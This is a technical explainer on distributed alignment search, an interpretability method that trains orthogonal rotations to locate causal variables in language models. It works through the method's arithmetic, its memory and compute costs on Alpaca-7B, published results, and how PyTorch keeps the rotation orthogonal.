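# Training subspace interventions on language models with billions of parameters

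## What a learned subspace intervention is and where its costs arise

A learned subspace intervention is a technique for testing whether a neural network reaches its answers by a particular algorithm. A researcher writes down the algorithm, picks one of its intermediate variables, and uses gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, to search for a set of directions inside the network that carries this variable. For the causal test, the researcher overwrites the network's internal values along those directions with values from a different input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

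*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), the original method of this kind. DAS belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which attempts to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks. Its theoretical basis is causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a more complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out this theory in general form.

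### The residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. The result is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as the channel through which the layers communicate.

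This vector has d entries, where d is the model's hidden dimension. It ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones; LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, has d = 4,096. The entries are activations, which change with every input, whereas the model's weights are fixed after training. A model with 32 layers that processes 50 tokens produces 1,600 of these vectors, one for each token at each layer, and an intervention could target any of them.

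### Swapping activations between two inputs

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a source and a base. The researcher runs the network on the source and records some of its activations, then runs it on the base, replaces the corresponding activations with the recorded values, and lets the remaining layers run.

Geiger and colleagues used a task that shows what such a swap can establish. The input is four objects, and the correct answer is True if the left pair and the right pair are both equal or both unequal. A natural algorithm computes two intermediate variables, "left pair equal" and "right pair equal", and compares them. The answer is False for both the base (A, A, B, C), where only the left pair is equal, and the source (D, E, F, F), where only the right pair is equal. If the source's value of "left pair equal" replaces the base's, both variables are false and the algorithm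 outputs True. A network that follows this algorithm should therefore switch to True when the researcher copies over only the activations that hold "left pair equal". Copying all the activations would leave the output at False, because that is the answer for the source.

### Why DAS rotates the activations first

The simplest version of this experiment copies individual neurons, which are single entries of the activation vector. It works only if those neurons encode no other variable. Geiger and colleagues show how it can fail, using a network of two neurons that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. The weights rotate the input pair by 20 degrees. The network then adds the two neurons' values, subtracts 1.8, and outputs true if the result is positive. It gives the correct output for all four possible inputs.

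Now let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Giving the base the first input of the source should produce "true". The first neuron has the value −0.34 in the base run and 0.60 in the source run, and copying it across gives a total of −0.26, which means "false". This failure comes from the choice of coordinates, and it wrongly suggests that the network does not compute AND from two separate inputs. If the researcher first rotates the two activations back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate equals the first input and the second coordinate equals the second. Swapping the first coordinate then gives a total of 0.08, and the network outputs "true".

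The transformer architecture gives a general reason to expect this. Layers take their input from the residual stream through linear maps and add their output through linear maps, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The architecture therefore gives no individual coordinate a special meaning. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain that a feature should then contribute roughly 1/√d of its magnitude to each coordinate, which is 1/64 for d = 4,096. However, they found that real models depart from this. In a model with 200 million parameters and d = 1,280, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values, which they provisionally attribute to Adam, the standard optimizer for training such models. The case for rotating still holds despite these outliers,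 because the possible rotations include the one that leaves every coordinate unchanged.

DAS therefore trains a full rotation R, a d × d orthogonal matrix whose columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Multiplying an activation h by the transpose, Rᵀh, gives its coordinates along those columns. The intervention swaps the first k of these coordinates, then multiplies by R to convert the result back to neuron activations.

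### An example in four dimensions

*What is DAS doing?*, a set of notes on the method, uses an activation with four entries in which the second and third carry the variable, so the rotation only has to reorder the entries. The arithmetic is more instructive when the variable lies across all four neurons. Let d = 4 and k = 2, and let the columns of R be

- r₁ = ½ (1, 1, 1, 1)
- r₂ = ½ (1, −1, 1, −1)
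- r₃ = ½ (1, 1, −1, −1)
- r₄ = ½ (1, −1, −1, 1)

Suppose that r₁ and r₂ carry the variable and that r₃ and r₄ carry everything else.

| Step | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Activation h | (5, 0, −1, −2) | (5, 0, 1, 4) |
| Rotate: Rᵀh | (1, 3, 4, 2) | (5, 1, 0, 4) |
| Swap the first two coordinates | (5, 1, 4, 2) | |
| Rotate back: multiply by R | (6, 3, 0, 1) | |

For example, the first rotated coordinate of the base is ½ (5 + 0 − 1 − 2) = 1. After rotating back, the first neuron's value is ½ (5 + 1 + 4 + 2) = 6.

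Swapping two coordinates changed all four neurons. Copying neurons from the source could not have had the same effect, because the values 6 and 3 occur in neither activation. The first two neurons are identical in both runs, so copying them would change nothing, and copying the last two would make the base identical to the source. The columns r₃ and r₄ only add back what the base already had, so later versions of the method can omit them and train a d × k matrix.

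### The training objective and the measure of success

In practice nobody knows R beforehand. DAS starts from an arbitrary orthogonal matrix and adjusts it to minimise

L(R) = Σ CE( A(b, s), N_R(b, s) )

where the sum runs over pairs of a base b and a source s. A(b, s) is the output of the algorithm on b after its variable has taken the value it has on s. N_R(b, s) is the probability distribution that the network gives over possible outputs on b after the matching swap. CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of how far the second is from the first. When the algorithm gives one definite answer, the cross-entropy is simply minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to this answer: 0.11 if the probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1.

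Training changes only R, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed. The researcher has to choose the layer, the token and the rank k by hand. Training can be short. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) uses DAS to look for a subspace that separates metaphorical from literal language, and runs Adam for 1,000 steps. On even steps it moves literal representations into metaphor prompts, and on odd steps it does the reverse.

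Researchers then usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If IIA is 100% over all inputs, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network with respect to the variables being tested. Below 100%, IIA measures how well the algorithm approximates the network.

However, IIA needs a baseline, because chance gives about 50% when two answers are equally frequent, and a trained rotation can beat chance even in a network that cannot do the task. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights that could not solve the equality task. IIA did not rise in small networks, but it did rise as they widened the hidden layer to orders of magnitude more than the 16 dimensions of the input. They take the experiment as a check that DAS cannot construct new behaviour from random structure,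 which seems right for small networks. The result for wide networks is a reason for caution with large models, where DAS has far more random structure to search.

### The first models

The first DAS experiments used small networks. For the equality task, Geiger and colleagues trained feed-forward networks with three layers and a hidden size of 16 or 32. DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer of the smaller network with eight dimensions for each variable, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%.

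Their other model was BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers and d = 768, which they fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs from it by a single word. In layer 9, two subspaces of 256 dimensions each again gave 100%. They could look only at the special token from which BERT makes its final classification, because they estimated that a single rotation over the vectors of all tokens together would have about 15.4 billion parameters. They report convergence in under ten minutes on one graphics card with 11 GB of memory, although their runtime comparison lists 1,105 seconds (about 18 minutes) for the BERT task.

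### Where the costs arise

On a model with billions of parameters, four things cost memory or time:

1. storing the frozen model, whose own weights do not change;
2. running it forward and backward;
3. storing and updating the trained matrix while keeping it orthogonal;
4. repeating the training for different layers, token positions and ranks.

The first three share the limited memory of the graphics processor (GPU). During ordinary training, this memory holds the model's weights; the activations, which are saved during the forward pass and used to compute gradients in the backward pass; the gradients, one number per trained parameter; and the optimizer's running averages. Adam keeps two averages per trained parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. Hugging Face's *Visualize and understand GPU memory in PyTorch* (2024) works through a model with 1.5 billion parameters at 4 bytes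 each. The weights take 6 GB, and by the same formulas the gradients take another 6 GB and the running averages 12 GB, before any activations.

Freezing the model removes most of this memory, because gradients and running averages are stored only for trainable parameters (Red Hat, 2026). If d is 2,048, a full rotation matrix has 4.2 million entries and takes 17 MB, and its gradient and running averages add about 50 MB. The frozen weights still take 6 GB, so for a single token position the model takes far more memory than the matrix.

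The memory needed for activations is harder to predict. Hugging Face counted about 5 million activations per token in the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, or 20 MB, so about 300 tokens of input take as much memory as the weights. Red Hat's rule of thumb gives much less, since it counts only one vector of length d per layer and token. A DAS run does not have to save all the activations. *Autograd mechanics* explains that PyTorch, the library used for most of this work, records an operation for the backward pass only if at least one of its inputs needs a gradient. Nothing below the intervention needs one. Above it, the gradient has to travel from the output back through every frozen layer to reach R, although the frozen weights themselves store no gradient, as a reply in the forum thread *Backpropagation with requires_grad=False* confirms. Training an intervention in an early layer therefore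 takes more memory and computation than training one near the output. The source run takes less computation than the base run because it can stop at the layer where the researcher records the activations.

The number of entries in the trained matrix grows with the square of the hidden dimension d, so doubling d quadruples it. An ordinary gradient step would leave the matrix's columns slightly too long or no longer perpendicular, so rotating back would not undo the rotation. The software therefore has to keep constructing a new orthogonal matrix during training, which takes additional computation and, in PyTorch's standard procedure, enough memory for several copies of the matrix.

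A trained subspace belongs to one layer and one token position, and the variable could be anywhere, so training has to be repeated at different locations, which multiplies the compute required. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS also requires a manual search over the subspace's rank, k. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretability at Scale* that for a vector with 1,024 entries this means, in principle, 1,024 separate training runs. Their variant, Boundless DAS, learns the size of the subspace together with the rotation.

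Other researchers fix the rank and use their computation to train interventions at more locations. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) sets k = 1 and trains an intervention at every layer and every position of its sentence templates. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of how language models process certain grammatical constructions, also covers every layer and position. It uses five random seeds for each intervention and adds a control intervention trained on flipped labels. For a model with 32 layers and sentences of ten tokens, this design would require 1,600 training runs, not counting the controls.

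## A full rotation trained on Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters

Alpaca is a version of LLaMA-7B that Stanford researchers fine-tuned to follow instructions. It has 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096, more than five times that of BERT-base. In 2023 Wu and colleagues trained full rotations on it with Boundless DAS, the variant that learns the size of the subspace. They published enough detail for readers to work out how the training used time and memory.

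### The task and the hypotheses

Wu and colleagues call their task the price tagging game. A typical prompt tells Alpaca to say yes only if something costs between 1.60 and 4.11 dollars, otherwise no, and then gives an amount such as 0.32 dollars. They needed a task that involved an intermediate variable and that the model was good at. They tried mathematics, logic and code on several models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, but the models did badly on most of these tasks. Alpaca answers 85% of the price tagging prompts correctly when the two bounds are between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart.

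The natural algorithm computes two true-or-false variables, "above the lower bound" and "below the upper bound", and outputs Yes if both are true. Suppose the base prompt has bounds of 2.50 and 7.50 and an amount of 1.50, which is too low, and the source prompt has bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 and an amount of 9.50, which is too high. The answer to both prompts is No. Replacing the base's value of "above the lower bound" with the source's makes both variables true, so the algorithm outputs Yes.

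Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms: this one, a version of it in which "above the lower bound" is the only intermediate variable, and two alternatives. One alternative computes the midpoint between the bounds and checks how far the amount is from it. The other passes on both bounds as a single variable. All four give the right answer to every prompt, so distinguishing them requires interventions.

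### Why a movable boundary needs every column of R

Boundless DAS replaces the fixed rank k with a boundary that gradient descent can move. This requires a gradual swap, so each coordinate gets a weight between 0 (keep the base's value) and 1 (take the source's value). For a subspace that extends from boundary a to boundary b, coordinate i has the weight

mᵢ = σ((i − a)/β) · σ((b − i)/β)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the temperature β sets how gradual the transition is. The modified activation is

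R [ (1 − m) ∘ Rᵀh_base + m ∘ Rᵀh_source ]

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Wu and colleagues lower β from 50 to 0.1 in the course of training. With a = 0 and b = 400, the weights change as follows:

| Coordinate | Weight at β = 50 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 390 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 410 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 500 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 800 | 0.0003 | 0.00 |

Early in training, coordinates on both sides of the boundary affect the output. The gradient raises b if the loss would fall when coordinate 450 took more of the source's value, and lowers b if the loss would fall when coordinate 350 kept more of the base's value. The boundary can therefore settle anywhere between 0 and 4,096, and a column of R outside the subspace may be inside it a few hundred steps later, so R needs all 4,096 columns. With a fixed rank k, R would need only the first k columns.

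Most of these columns turn out to be unnecessary. In a sample of 100 runs that Wu and colleagues examined, the boundary shrank to 5–10% of the coordinates (roughly 200 to 400) when the method found a variable, and to zero when it didn't. IIA held steady as the boundary shrank in the successful runs. So even in a successful run, at least 90% of the trained columns end up outside the subspace, but nobody could have known beforehand how many.

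### One training step

Wu (2023), in *Boundless DAS*, a tutorial for the software library pyvene, reproduces part of the experiment and shows the code for each step. It trains a rotation for "above the lower bound" at a single location, the output of layer 15 at token 80, which is the last token of the prompt. Alpaca's layers are numbered from 0 to 31, so 16 layers lie above the swap. A training step goes like this:

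1. Alpaca runs on 16 source prompts, and the code records the output of layer 15 at token 80. This gives 16 vectors with 4,096 entries each.
2. Alpaca runs on the 16 matching base prompts up to the same place. The code multiplies the base and source vectors by Rᵀ, mixes their coordinates according to the weights m, multiplies by R and writes the result back to token 80.
3. Layers 16 to 31 process the modified activations, and the model outputs its probabilities for the next token. The code compares them with the answer that the algorithm predicts.
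4. The gradient travels back from the output through layers 31 to 16 until it reaches the swap, where it yields gradients for R and for the boundary.
5. After four such batches, or 64 pairs, Adam updates R and the boundary, and the code lowers the temperature.

The published objective is only the cross-entropy in step 3. The tutorial's code adds the boundary to the loss, which directly rewards small subspaces.

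The code switches off gradients for all of Alpaca's weights before training starts. The model then has 0 trainable parameters and the intervention has 16,777,218, which is 4,096² plus two numbers for the mask. The layers above the swap have to keep some of their activations for the backward pass. Multiplying by a frozen weight matrix doesn't require storing the input vector, because the backward pass needs only the matrix. (Ordinary training would also need the vector, to compute the gradient of the weights.) The normalisation steps, the attention weights and the nonlinear functions do need values from the forward pass.

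PyTorch tracks gradients for whole tensors, so it stores these values for all 80 tokens, even though a swap at the last token cannot affect the earlier ones. For the layers below the swap and for the source run, it stores only the vectors that enter the swap.

One can put numbers on this for each choice of layer. In LLaMA-7B, the widest part of each layer works with vectors of 11,008 entries. The backward pass needs about three of these per token, or 66 KB in 16-bit numbers, and the attention and normalisation steps bring the total to something like 0.1 MB per layer and token. For a batch of 16 prompts with 80 tokens each, this gives the following rough estimates:

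| Swap at the output of | Layers in the backward pass | Activations kept |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 31 | 4 GB |
| Layer 15 | 16 | 2 GB |
| Layer 30 | 1 | 0.1 GB |

These figures would be four times as large if each update used one batch of 64 instead of four batches of 16 run one after another.

### What fills the memory

The rotation matrix R needs little memory compared with the model. Its 16.8 million entries take 67 MB as 32-bit numbers, the gradient takes another 67 MB, and Adam's two running averages take 134 MB. The total of 268 MB is about 2% of the 14 GB that Alpaca's 7 billion weights take at 2 bytes each. The procedure that keeps R orthogonal needs further copies of the matrix, but even ten would add only 0.7 GB. If Wu and colleagues had known that 410 columns would be enough, they could have left out the rest and saved about 240 MB, which is less than the activations from two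 layers take for the batch above.

Applying R takes little time as well. A forward pass needs about two arithmetic operations per weight and token, or 1.1 trillion for a prompt of 80 tokens. Rotating the base and source vectors and rotating the result back takes about 100 million operations, roughly a ten-thousandth as many. This count excludes the work of keeping R orthogonal, which does not depend on the number of prompts in the batch.

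The number of entries in the rotation matrix grows with the square of the number of tokens it covers, so a rotation over ten tokens has a hundred times as many entries as a rotation over one. Stanford's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), the project page for the Alpaca study, lists this growth as a limit of the method but wrongly calls it exponential.

### One run and the whole sweep

For each location, Wu and colleagues trained on 20,000 pairs of prompts for three epochs (passes through the data), or about 940 updates, using Adam, an effective batch size of 64 and 16-bit bfloat16 numbers. The learning rate was 0.001 for R and 0.01 for the boundary, which they wanted to converge faster. They checked the rotation on 200 other pairs every 200 steps, then tested the best version on 1,000 held-out pairs. One run fits on a single A100, a data-centre GPU, and takes about 1.5 hours.

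The whole study took roughly two weeks on two machines with eight A100s each. If all 16 GPUs worked without a break, this is

16 × 14 × 24 = 5,376 GPU-hours,

which is enough for about 3,600 runs of 1.5 hours. Both figures are upper bounds, because some of the GPUs will have been idle some of the time.

The main sweep accounts for much of this. Wu and colleagues trained at seven layers (0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30) and at every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt, about a dozen tokens. With four hypotheses and three random seeds, that makes 7 × 12 × 4 × 3 = 1,008 runs, or about 1,500 GPU-hours. They also trained at the token before the first digit, where the method should find nothing because the model has not yet processed the amount, and they retrained for one of the robustness tests.

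A single run is therefore about a thousandth of the main sweep. Dropping two of the hypotheses would have saved around 750 GPU-hours. A matrix with a tenth of the columns would have saved much less, because most of the computation in each run goes into the frozen model.

In Wu's tutorial, training at one location used 8,000 pairs instead of 20,000, and three epochs took only 23 minutes. After the swap, the model gave the predicted answer on 96% of 1,000 test pairs, compared with the 92% of ordinary prompts it answered correctly in the same notebook. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in some of their runs and suggest that a swap can occasionally put the model into a better state than before.

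Wu, Du and Pimentel (2023), in *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms*, trained the same intervention in the same layer at token 78. One epoch of 8,000 pairs took over 13 minutes, compared with seven to eight minutes per epoch in the other notebook, so any estimate in GPU-hours is rough. They wanted to explain why several tokens seem to carry the same variable. Tokens 75 and 80 both align with "above the lower bound", and they asked how the model behaves if the two receive contradictory values. A sweep that stops at the first token that aligns would miss the other tokens that carry the variable.

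### What the rotations found

The two algorithms that check the amount against the bounds did much better than the two alternatives. The table gives the best IIA over all layers and tokens, along with the approximate IIA when a random rotation replaces the trained one.

| Intermediate variable | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| "Above the lower bound" | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "Above the lower bound" and "below the upper bound" | 0.86 | 0.50 |
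| Midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Both bounds as one variable | 0.72 | 0.60 |

These figures are maxima over many locations, and Wu and colleagues report the best of three seeds at each location, so they are all somewhat inflated. But this selection inflates the results for all four hypotheses alike, and with 1,000 test pairs the sampling error is only about one percentage point, too small to explain a gap of 14 points or more.

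The pattern of IIA across locations is also informative, which is a reason to make the sweep thorough. For the two algorithms that check the bounds, IIA is high in a few places and close to the baseline elsewhere. The variables appear around layer 10 at token 75, shortly after the amount. They have much less effect at tokens 76 to 79, then reappear at the last token, from which the model produces its answer. For the two alternative algorithms, IIA is mediocre almost everywhere.

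To test whether swapping a few hundred arbitrary directions would be enough, Wu and colleagues replaced the trained matrix with a random one and kept the learned boundary. At layer 10 and token 75, with both bounds as variables, IIA fell from 0.83 to 0.53, so the particular directions matter.

Training could still find useful directions by chance despite this control, as it did in the wide random networks of Geiger and colleagues. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained rotations on the first layer of a LLaMA-7B with random weights, which gets almost none of the prompts right. IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token, while always giving the most frequent answer would score 66%. Training had found directions that push the model towards "yes" or "no" but do not distinguish the two cases, and Wu and colleagues could just as well find directions that push it towards "dog" and "give".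 IIA fell to 0% on every robustness check and when they moved the rotation to a second random model.

The robustness checks are therefore the best evidence that the result for Alpaca is genuine. A rotation trained only on prompts with the bounds 5.49 and 8.49 reached an IIA of 0.94 on those prompts and 0.95 on prompts with the bounds 2.51 and 5.51. With irrelevant sentences in front of the prompt, the best IIA was 0.83. It was also 0.83 when the instruction asked for True or False instead of yes or no, but the alignment got worse in the top layers at the last token, where the model is already computing which specific word to output. Wu and colleagues expect very large models to be more prone to chance alignments, so such checks matter more as d grows.

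A swap may also create activations that the network never produces by itself, and neither control addresses this. The DAS loss depends only on the output, so it doesn't penalize such activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds a second term to the loss to counteract them.

### Carrying in addition, with 1,024 training pairs

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) later used the same method on a model of the same size and found no usable subspace. The model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, also has 32 layers and d = 4,096. Dalton looked for the carry in written addition, the 1 that passes to the next column when a column adds up to 10 or more. Dalton trained separate interventions on the version after supervised fine-tuning and on the final version, which had also gone through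 reinforcement learning.

The base and the source were four-digit additions with opposite carries into the tens or hundreds column. Dalton chose them so that swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. He used 1,024 pairs for training, 256 for choosing between candidates and 64 for the final test. The candidates covered four layers and two positions in the text, one after the preceding column and one immediately before the target column. The best candidate in both versions of the model was at layer 7, immediately before the target column. Dalton then compared three seeds there.

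The learned subspaces had 2,137 and 2,102 dimensions, a little over half of the residual stream. The swap produced the predicted answer in one of the 64 test pairs (1.6%) for the fine-tuned version and eight (12.5%) for the final one.

Having too few training pairs to determine the rotation does not by itself explain Dalton's result. A rotation of this size has d(d − 1)/2, or 8.4 million, independent parameters, and Dalton had one training pair for every 8,200 of them. Wu and colleagues had about 20 times as many pairs, or one for every 420 parameters. That is also far too few to determine a rotation, but their subspaces carried over to new prompts.

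Accuracy on the training pairs would help to settle this. A rotation that had memorised the 1,024 pairs would do well on them and badly on all others, while one that had never found a carry to swap would do badly on both. Dalton reports accuracy only on pairs outside the training set, and both the test results and the 3.1% and 9.4% on the pairs used to choose between candidates fit either explanation. The width of the subspaces doesn't settle it either, since a boundary that started in the middle and hardly moved would also end up near half. There is also no run with more data.

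The two experiments also differ in more than the amount of data. In price tagging the model has to produce one of two words, and a random rotation gets about half of them right. In the carry experiment the model has to get a whole number right, so a useless intervention scores close to zero, and 12.5% is not comparable with an IIA of 0.90. Dalton also searched far fewer locations. A linear swap at one token would miss a carry that the model spreads over several tokens or stores nonlinearly, however many pairs there were.

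Another of Dalton's experiments counts against a shortage of data being the only problem. At layer 27, it replaced the complete activations of the eight tokens before the target column with those from a problem with the opposite carry. This requires no training, yet it never produced the predicted answer on 64 pairs. The result is weak evidence about layer 7. Replacing complete activations can also fail where swapping a subspace would work, because it copies everything else the tokens encode. Dalton concludes that the results cannot distinguish between a distributed or nonlinear carry, the wrong locations, poor optimisation and a wrong assumption about the algorithm.

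One could test whether 1,024 pairs are too few by training at the same location on increasingly large sets and comparing accuracy on the training pairs with accuracy on new ones. An even simpler test would be to return to price tagging and train on 1,024 pairs at layer 15 and token 80, where 8,000 pairs are enough. At the speed of Wu's tutorial, three epochs would take about three minutes.

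## Keeping the rotation orthogonal during training

The swap in DAS works only if multiplying by R undoes multiplication by Rᵀ. An ordinary gradient step doesn't preserve this property, because it adjusts every entry of R separately.

Take d = 2 and let R start as the identity matrix, with columns (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose a gradient step moves the first column to (1, 0.1). The activation (2, 3) now has the rotated coordinates 2 · 1 + 3 · 0.1 = 2.3 and 3, and multiplying by R gives

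2.3 · (1, 0.1) + 3 · (0, 1) = (2.3, 3.23)

Both neurons have changed even though nothing has been swapped yet. In a real swap, the same error alters the part of the activation that the intervention should leave alone, so a change in the output no longer shows that the swapped directions carry the variable. Gradient descent could also lower the loss simply by making R larger, since doubling R quadruples the activation that comes back, whatever the subspace contains.

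If Adam updated R directly, small changes to its columns could add up. At the Alpaca study's learning rate of 0.001, one step could change each entry by about 0.001 and a column of 4,096 entries by about 0.001 × √4,096 = 0.064. If every step were perpendicular to the column, the column's length would grow from 1 to √(1 + 940 × 0.064²) ≈ 2.2 over the 940 updates of one run.

R would not have to be orthogonal if the intervention used the true inverse R⁻¹ in place of the transpose, and Wu and colleagues define the intervention for any invertible R. But the program would then have to invert R after every update, and if two columns came to point in nearly the same direction, the inverse would greatly amplify rounding errors. The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose, which takes no extra computation and doesn't amplify rounding errors.

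The usual solution is an orthogonal parametrisation. The optimizer updates numbers that can take any value, and a formula turns them into a matrix that is always orthogonal. The gradient passes back through the formula to the numbers.

### The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix

A matrix A is skew-symmetric if Aᵀ = −A. Its diagonal is zero, and each entry above the diagonal is minus its mirror image below, which leaves d(d − 1)/2 free numbers. PyTorch's *torch.linalg.matrix_exp* defines the exponential of a matrix by the same series as for ordinary numbers:

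exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + A⁴/24 + …

If R = exp(A), then Rᵀ = exp(Aᵀ) = exp(−A), which is the inverse of exp(A). R is therefore orthogonal for every skew-symmetric A.

For d = 2 there is one free number, θ, and A has the rows (0, −θ) and (θ, 0). Since A² = −θ²I, the even powers add up to cos θ and the odd powers to sin θ. The result has the rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ), which is a rotation by the angle θ. For 20 degrees, the angle in the AND network, θ = 0.3491. The first column of R changes as follows when one adds more terms of the series:

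| Terms included | First column | Length |
|---|---|---|
| I + A | (1.0000, 0.3491) | 1.0592 |
| up to A²/2 | (0.9391, 0.3491) | 1.0019 |
| up to A³/6 | (0.9391, 0.3420) | 0.9994 |
| up to A⁴/24 | (0.9397, 0.3420) | 1.0000 |

An ordinary gradient step would give I + A, which has a column that is 6% too long. The higher-order terms bring that column back to length one.

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix has determinant 1, so it is never a reflection. This doesn't restrict DAS, because flipping the sign of a column leaves the subspace unchanged.

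De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) used the same method in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* to study whether the individual neurons of the residual stream mean anything. They rotated the activations of 12 language models to make single coordinates match other models, brain scans or linguistic features as closely as possible. They trained A with Adam, starting from A = 0, so R = I. The original neurons matched slightly better than randomly rotated ones (an average correlation of 0.27 against 0.25 in the comparison between models), so they are not an arbitrary choice of coordinates, but the trained rotations matched much better than either.

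### The Cayley transform, Householder reflections and QR

The Cayley transform also starts from a skew-symmetric A but replaces the series with a fraction:

R = (I + A/2)(I − A/2)⁻¹

The program computes the transform by solving one system of linear equations. In two dimensions, the transform rotates by 2 · arctan(θ/2), which is 19.8 degrees for the θ above. It can get arbitrarily close to a half-turn but can't produce one exactly, because θ would have to be infinite.

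A Householder reflection uses a vector v:

H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv)

The reflection H reverses the direction v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. With v = (1, −1), for example, H swaps the two coordinates. Every reflection is orthogonal, and so is any product of reflections. A product of k reflections can produce k orthonormal columns, and training adjusts the entries of their vectors v.

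QR decomposition splits an arbitrary matrix Z into Z = RU, where R has orthonormal columns and U has zeros below the diagonal. One way to compute R is to scale the first column of Z to length one, subtract from the second column its component along the first, scale what is left to length one, and continue in the same way. For the damaged matrix with columns (1, 0.1) and (0, 1), R has columns (0.995, 0.100) and (−0.100, 0.995), which is a rotation by 5.7 degrees. Training updates Z, and the swap uses only R.

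Many different Z produce the same R. For example, multiplying a column of Z by ten does not change R, but a later step of the same size turns that column only about a tenth as far.

The figures below count the multiplications in the forward computation, so the product of two d × d matrices takes d³. The figure for the exponential is based on an assumed round number of ten matrix products, since the actual number depends on the size of A. *torch_matrix_exp function*, the R documentation for the same function, attributes the algorithm to Bader, Blanes and Casas, who replace the series with a polynomial.

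| Formula | k columns | Full rotation (k = d) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10 d³ | 10 d³ |
| Cayley transform | 4/3 d³ | 4/3 d³ |
| Householder reflections | dk² − k³/3 | 2/3 d³ |
| QR decomposition | 2dk² − 2k³/3 | 4/3 d³ |

For Alpaca, d³ is 69 billion, so one exponential would take about 1.4 trillion arithmetic operations, including additions. Running the model on one 80-token prompt takes 1.1 trillion.

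### What PyTorch computes

Wu and colleagues kept R orthogonal with PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.parametrizations.orthogonal*, which offers the matrix exponential, the Cayley transform and Householder reflections. The default is the exponential for square matrices and Householder reflections for matrices with more rows than columns. According to the documentation, the exponential and the Cayley transform often make training converge faster but take longer to compute for very thin matrices.

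PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.utils.parametrizations* shows why the computation takes longer. With the exponential or the Cayley transform, the function pads a d × k matrix with zeros to d × d, computes a full rotation and keeps only the first k columns. The table therefore lists the same amount of computation for every k. Training fewer columns with these methods reduces the number of trainable parameters, but not the computation needed for orthogonalisation.

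For a square matrix X of trainable numbers, the function goes through four steps:

1. It copies the lower triangle of X and sets the rest to zero.
2. It subtracts the transpose, which gives a skew-symmetric matrix A.
3. It computes exp(A).
4. It multiplies the result by a stored orthogonal matrix B, so that R = B exp(A).

Training begins with A = 0, so B is the starting value of R. PyTorch calls this scheme dynamic trivialization and recommends it for faster convergence, though it uses some extra memory. Despite the name, B stays fixed during an ordinary training run, because the code replaces it only when a programmer assigns a new matrix. B is always d × d, even for a tall matrix with Householder reflections. For d = 4,096 it takes 67 MB in 32-bit numbers, however few columns are trained. A programmer can switch B off, but then cannot choose the starting matrix when using the exponential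 or the Cayley transform.

Half of X has no effect on R, because the function drops everything above the diagonal in step 1 and the diagonal cancels in step 2. For Alpaca, only 8.4 million of the 16.8 million numbers in X influence R. The others always have a gradient of zero, but PyTorch still stores that gradient and Adam keeps two averages for each. About 134 of the 268 MB estimated earlier for the matrix, its gradient and its averages are therefore unnecessary.

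The function attaches these steps to the matrix through PyTorch's general parametrisation mechanism. The spectral normalisation function in the same file also uses this mechanism, and according to its documentation, the computation runs every time a program accesses the matrix. A swap needs R three times: to rotate the base vector, to rotate the source vector and to rotate the result back. If the code accesses R separately each time, an update with four batches computes twelve exponentials, and a run of 940 updates computes about 11,000, although R changes only 940 times. Reading R once per batch and reusing it reduces the twelve exponentials per update to four.

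On Alpaca the difference is noticeable but not large. With a swap at layer 15, the model's own computation is roughly equal to two forward passes for each pair of prompts, or 140 trillion operations for the 64 pairs in an update. Twelve exponentials would add about 12% and four about 4%, not counting the backward pass through the exponential.

### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so R is never exactly orthogonal. In the documentation's example, where R has 20 columns of 40 entries each, RᵀR differs from the identity matrix by about 0.0000005 in total. These errors don't build up during training, because PyTorch computes R afresh from the trained parameters instead of updating the previous R.

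The bfloat16 format that Wu and colleagues used rounds each number by up to 0.4%. If a program computes R in 32-bit numbers and then converts it to bfloat16, the rounding errors in the 16.8 million entries largely average out. By a rough estimate, rotating an activation and rotating it back changes it by 0.2% of its length. Storing the activation itself in bfloat16 causes an error of about the same size, so the error from rounding R shouldn't matter much.

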